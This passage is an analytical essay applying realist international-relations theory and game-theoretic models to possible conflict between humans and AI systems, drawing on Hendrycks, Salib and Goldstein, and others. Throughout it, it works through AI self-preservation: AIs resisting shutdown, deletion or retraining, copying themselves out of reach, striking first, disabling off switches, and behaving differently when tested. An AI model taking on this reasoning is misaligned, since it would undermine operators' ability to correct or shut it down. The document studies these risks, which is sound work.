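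More control reduces only some dangers. If the remaining risk is a mistake in the vaccine's formula, a second factory using the same formula would repeat the mistake. Studying the formula would help more, and that might take a few more tests or an enormous number of computers. If the factory made no difference to the risk, an agent that cared only about avoiding the bad outcome would be indifferent to taking it, so a small penalty for doing so would still be useful as a tiebreaker.

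Resistance can deter even an agent that cares only about its chance of success, because an agent that is already very safe risks a lot for a small gain when it gambles. The formula for provoked risk implied the same for states. Suppose seizing the factory has a small chance of backfiring and ruining the delivery. The agent has a 99.9 percent chance of success with the extra checks alone, so it should not seize the factory if the chance of backfiring is more than about 0.09 percent.

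If an agent faces a 1 percent risk of shutdown at each of 500 steps, complying gives it less than a 1 percent chance of surviving them all, so it would attempt a takeover even if it expected a 95 percent chance of failure. The same objective makes the agent extremely cautious when its ordinary prospects are good and reckless when they are poor. Japan's leaders made a similar choice when they started a war they did not expect to win because they thought the alternative was certain decline.

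## Humans and AI systems as rivals without a common protector

In the examples so far, people shut the agent down with a fixed probability, whatever it did. Real people would watch the agent and respond. Suppose an AI that runs a power grid copies itself onto servers in another country, so that neither a fault nor a shutdown order can interrupt its work. It may mean no harm, but its operators can no longer correct it or turn it off, and they have a reason to hunt down the copies. This is a security dilemma, because the AI made its operators less safe by protecting itself.

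Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a similar danger. People could probably stop an AI only before it became superintelligent, or far more capable than any human. They would therefore fear waiting too long, and the AI would expect them to try to shut it down. Each side might want to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate. Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, argues that the best-known writers on AI risk worry about an AI that carries out its assigned objective in a disastrous way, but have neglected the possibility that an AI would deliberately attack people because it saw them as a threat to its existence.

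### Realism applied to AI agents

A textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024), applies structural realism to AI. This is the branch of realism, shared by Waltz and Mearsheimer, that traces competition to the international system and not to human nature. According to the textbook, an AI would be in a position much like a state's if five conditions held:

1. It tries to preserve itself.
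2. No higher authority protects it.
3. Others can harm it, for example by hacking it.
4. It has long-term goals and pursues them rationally.
5. It can't be sure what other agents intend.

These conditions are close to Mearsheimer's five assumptions about great powers. An AI might meet the first condition because survival helps with most goals, or because agents that preserve themselves will eventually outnumber those that don't.

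The second condition needs more explanation, since most AI systems work inside countries that have police and courts. Hendrycks describes four situations in which an AI would have nobody to call for help:

- It operates outside the control of any company or government, and has no rights.
- It takes part in crime, so asking officials for protection would expose it.
- The institutions around it are failing, because a competitor is destroying its company or because of a war or a pandemic.
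- It advises political leaders or helps to run armed forces, and so takes on the insecurity of the state it serves.

The last of these is ordinary competition between states, with an AI doing some of the work. The list also leaves out the most common case, an AI that a company owns and runs. Such an AI has no protector against the company itself, though the company does protect it from thieves and hackers.

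Hendrycks proposes remedies for these conditions. Research on transparency might let AIs verify one another's intentions, and research on control might let them credibly commit not to attack. Better shared defenses against cyberattacks and biological weapons would make aggression less rewarding.

The textbook also describes an AI that has good reason to shut itself down. The AI guards a sensitive database on the server it runs on and detects an intruder. Turning off the server may be the best way to keep the intruder out, especially if the AI is confident that its operators, acting as something close to a protector, will understand what happened and restore it.

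### An AI that its owner can delete

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein imagine an AI with roughly human abilities and somewhat different goals from those of the company that made it. The law treats the AI as property, so the company may delete or retrain it at will. The company has a commercial reason to do so, because an AI whose goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The company keeps the benefits of the replacement, while everyone shares the risk that the old AI fights back. Because the police and the courts would support the company, the AI has to treat them as opponents too.

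In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans and AIs each choose whether to attack or ignore the other side. An attack is an attempt to permanently disempower the other side, since anything less invites a counterattack. Shutting an AI down or retraining it counts as an attack. The payoffs to each side are as follows.

| | The other side ignores it | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A side that ignores the other** | 3,000 | 0 |
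| **A side that attacks** | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking whatever the other does. If the other side holds back, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000. If the other side attacks, attacking yields 1,000 instead of 0. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

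It is also a conflict of aims, not a security dilemma. Each side would attack even if it were certain the other meant to leave it alone, because victory would let it use the other side's resources. In Glaser's terms, both sides are greedy, so reassuring them would not help.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that a one-sided attack is worth more than peace. Suppose that war would destroy so much that even a successful surprise attack paid only 2,500. If p is the probability that the other side attacks, attacking is then better when

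1,000p + 2,500(1 − p) > 3,000(1 − p),

which means when p is above 1/3. That is a stag hunt with the same threshold as the first example of two states deciding whether to arm. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. This is a sensible way to test a remedy, but it gives much less support to their claim that large-scale conflict is the default.

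Which game better describes the situation depends largely on the AI's goals. An AI that wants as many computer chips as possible gains by taking them from people, but one that wants only to keep running gains nothing from an attack if people will let it run.

Saklakov adds a human response to the AI's choice between complying and taking over, which the previous section described. If an AI would lose nothing by attempting a takeover, and both sides know it, there is no stable peace, because either the AI attacks or people shut it down first. Peace is possible only if the AI would be worse off for trying, which depends partly on how likely people are to shut it down. Take an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 that must give up the equivalent of 20 steps' reward to take over. It does better to comply as long as the risk of shutdown is below about 0.27 percent per step. If operators who fear a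 takeover raise the risk to 1 percent, they make a takeover worthwhile for the AI. Saklakov's formulas take the risk as given, so they leave out this spiral.

### A right not to be shut down

Salib and Goldstein consider one obvious remedy, a legal right for the AI not to be deleted or given new goals. People could still make the AI work for them full time. If they do and it obeys, it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from war, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI to its own goals. So there is peace, but only while people keep exploiting the AI. If they were more generous and left it alone, it would do better to attack them and get 5,000.

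The arrangement is fragile. No version of the right can keep the peace unless a one-sided attack was worth more than 4,000 to begin with, because the right has to give the AI more than 1,000 and leave people with more than 3,000.

The promise is also hard to believe. Whatever the AI gains from the right comes at people's expense, so people will always have a reason to repeal it. If they expect the AI to become stronger, they also have a reason to strike early, as Germany did in 1914. An AI that foresees this will behave as if it didn't have the right.

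Salib and Goldstein seem right about promises that are expensive to keep, but some are cheap. Storing a copy of a retired model costs a company very little. The possibility of being restored might matter a good deal to an AI that wants to go on existing, but it would be useless to one that has to finish a task this year.

### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI could then agree to design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. A court could enforce that agreement, whereas a contract not to destroy humanity would be useless because no court would survive a breach.

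Without courts, each sale is a small prisoner's dilemma, since a buyer who already has the goods does better by not paying. Courts change this by making cheaters pay damages. In the model, each completed exchange is then worth 3 to each side. A surprise attack could gain one side 5,000, but it would end trade forever, while two sides at peace can keep trading. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking.

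This calculation treats distant exchanges as being worth as much as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would in general only increase the number of exchanges required, but that isn't always true. If each exchange is worth 99.9 percent as much as the one before, the whole series is worth

3/(1 − 0.999) = 3,000,

however long it continues. That is the same as the original value of peace, so the prisoner's dilemma returns. For trade to be worth more than 5,000, each exchange must be worth more than 99.94 percent of the one before. Similarly, if every exchange carries some risk that trade will end, that risk must be below 0.06 percent. Larger exchanges would relax these conditions. Even so, a party that is impatient, or expects trade to end soon, has little reason to keep the peace. Japan attacked its main supplier of oil only after the oil had stopped.

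Even when trade is worth more than an attack, some danger remains because the game is now a stag hunt. If peaceful trade is worth V to each side, a side does better by striking first when the chance that the other will attack is above (V − 5,000)/(V − 4,000).

| Value of peaceful trade (V) | Chance of attack above which striking first pays |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 5,500 | 33% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
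| 10,000 | 83% |

Contract rights would therefore turn a conflict of aims into a security dilemma. This is an improvement, because reassurance could then work. But if trade were barely worthwhile, both sides would be ready to attack at the slightest suspicion. Salib and Goldstein recognize that the new game is a stag hunt. They suggest that granting the rights might itself reassure AIs, because people would be unlikely to grant them unless they intended to cooperate.

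The plan also requires people to have something that AIs want. At first, people own the computers. Later, they might have only their labor to offer, and AIs may come to outperform them at every task. Salib and Goldstein reply that a very capable AI may still find it worthwhile to hire people. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and could maintain its own servers better than any human technician. Every hour of computing spent steering repair robots is an hour it can't spend on primes, so it pays people to do the repairs. This works if the AI is short of computing power. If it is short of energy, which people also need, it would do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark."

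This reasoning, which economists call comparative advantage, explains why two parties do better by trading than by ignoring each other, but not why trade would be better than conquest. An AI that could easily take everything people own would compare the value of their labor with the value of all the land and energy they use.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading have less religious conflict today. In one experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. These results are encouraging, but none of them involves a trading partner that could become many times more powerful within a few years.

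### Why bargaining might fail

Fearon argues that rivals should usually have some settlement they both prefer to war, and Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this argument to AI. If each side has an even chance of winning, and war would destroy 20 percent of what they are fighting over, war is worth 40 percent of the total to each. Both should prefer any division that gives each more than 40 percent.

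No peaceful division can satisfy both sides if they disagree enough about who would win a war. If the winner would end up with 80 percent of the original total and each side thinks its own chance of winning is 70 percent, each expects 56 percent from a war, and they cannot both get that much by agreement. With milder overconfidence, such as 60 percent each, both expect 48 percent and would still do better with an equal split.

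Goldstein gives several reasons to expect humans and AIs to disagree seriously about who would win a war. A score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of winning. No such war has happened, and a biological weapon that kills people may do nothing to silicon. People may also refuse to believe that an AI could be a serious opponent. If they are certain they would win, they expect 80 percent of the total from a war, and no bargain is possible if the AI thinks its chance of winning is above 25 percent.

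A change in power creates the commitment problem that Germany faced with Russia. Russia's army was growing over several years, but AI abilities can improve suddenly, as developers train systems with more data and computing power or use AI to improve AI. Rivals have time to adjust their bargain in small steps only when power shifts gradually. Goldstein adds that an off switch is especially hard to bargain over because an AI that accepts one will be weaker in every later dispute, which was also the Finns' objection to giving Stalin their islands in 1939.

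War between humans and AIs might also be harder to limit once it began. Human enemies often observe limits they never formally agreed on, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling explained that such limits work because they are conspicuous, so each side expects the other to notice them. They also work better when both sides have something similar to lose. An AI may have no civilians for people to spare in return for the safety of their own, and its data centers may be inside human cities.

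Goldstein's proposals include measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth and designing AIs that analyze information as people do. The stranger ones include giving AIs a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that the two sides would have a border to respect, and publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster of equal value, an idea Goldstein takes from the physicist Leo Szilard. A territory might help to contain a war, but it could also give AIs a base that people couldn't inspect. Capping the growth of capabilities seems more promising, since it would prevent the sudden shift in power that makes promises hard to believe.

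### How AI systems differ from states

Developers can test an AI system in thousands of simulated crises and retrain it if they dislike the results. They may therefore be able to remove a conflict of aims before it becomes dangerous, which diplomats can rarely do. In 1897, for example, the British had no such way to test what the Kaiser would do with a battle fleet.

Rendall and colleagues note that leading AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result. Training also rewards a system's behavior without revealing much about the motives behind it, and many different goals can produce the same good behavior. Retraining would reassure people most, but an AI with goals of its own might resist it as strongly as deletion, and Salib and Goldstein count retraining as an attack.

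Humans and AIs also differ from rival states in that they do not live in anarchy, at least while the AIs are weak enough for governments to control. Salib and Goldstein use this point against realists who think that law matters little between rivals. Judges, police officers and company directors mostly obey the law, so changing it would change how they treat AIs. But a common authority doesn't protect both sides equally when it enforces one side's right to delete the other. An AI facing deletion is more like a subject whose ruler wants to kill him than like a small country with a dangerous neighbor. Hobbes thought that such a subject was free to resist, even though he gave rulers nearly unlimited power.

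The threat of punishment cannot deter an AI that already expects the worst possible outcome. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI with property and contracts would have something to lose, so courts could deter it by fining it or barring it from certain kinds of business. This would work only if the courts remained stronger than the AI.

The number of parties may also be unclear. The models treat "humans" and "AIs" as one player each. This could be realistic for AIs, since a million copies with the same goals might act as one. Copies also change what survival means, because an AI, unlike a conquered country, could be restored from a backup. It might accept the loss of one copy if others can finish its work. Secure copies could make an AI less likely to attack in a crisis, as missile submarines did for the superpowers. But as the power grid example suggests, they would also take away people's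 main way of correcting it.

People are less likely to act together. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests that an AI could send its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments that have little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. Such a government might side with the AI for the same reason some states joined Napoleon. The leading governments also fear one another, and Rendall and colleagues worry that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would lead both to neglect safety. Their fear of each other would then make both more likely to lose control of the AI.

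### When fear of resistance stops working

Defensive realists would hope that fear of resistance restrains an AI as it restrains a state. Hendrycks's textbook suggests that a community of agents might cooperate to stop any one of them from becoming too powerful, and that as one AI became more capable, its rivals would too. But such a check depends on the rivals keeping up with the most capable AI.

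Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems by their power relative to humanity. People can reliably control a low-power system, whatever its goals. A moderate-power system, with very roughly human-level abilities, might win or lose a conflict with people. A high-power system could reliably overpower everyone. The following table applies the bargaining model to all three, using invented figures for the war.

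| AI's power | Chance that the AI would win | Resources that war would destroy | Least the AI would accept for peace | Most that people could keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 20% | 4% | 96% |
| Moderate | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| High | 99% | 1% | 98% | 2% |

A peaceful division exists in every row, but people's share shrinks as the AI's power grows. In the last row, they keep only what isn't worth the AI's effort to take. The AI could also change the terms at any time.

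A low-power AI would ordinarily have no reason to attack, because it would almost certainly lose. The exception is an AI with nothing to lose, such as one that prioritizes its own safety and expects to be deleted tomorrow. Fear of resistance can therefore fail to deter a weak AI as well as an overwhelmingly strong one.

Salib and Goldstein think that an AI would need enormous power before it had nothing to fear or gain from people. It would have to win quickly and with few losses, before people could destroy what it wanted to capture. People could make an attack riskier with an off switch, even one that worked only some of the time, or with a system designed to cripple the production of advanced chips after a takeover. Such a system could go off by accident, though, and an AI planning an attack would have a strong reason to disable it first.

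Rights could also help a moderate-power AI become a high-power one. An AI that can own property can buy computing power, improve itself and pay for political influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons, require them to disclose how they use their computing power, and deny them any right to privacy or to copy themselves freely. They still expect rights to reduce the risk overall, because without rights a moderate-power AI would attack anyway. That is true in their prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt the AI might have remained peaceful without any new rights, and granting them could strengthen a potential enemy without preventing a war.

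Resistance also has to begin in time. Germany spent sixteen years building a fleet whose ships the British could more or less count. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. People might therefore not notice when a moderate-power system was about to become a high-power one. An AI that expected to make this transition would have a good reason to keep the peace until then, as a rising state does while it is still weak. An AI with no wish to expand would also keep the peace, so years of good behavior from a moderate-power system would be only weak evidence of how it would act once nobody could stop it.
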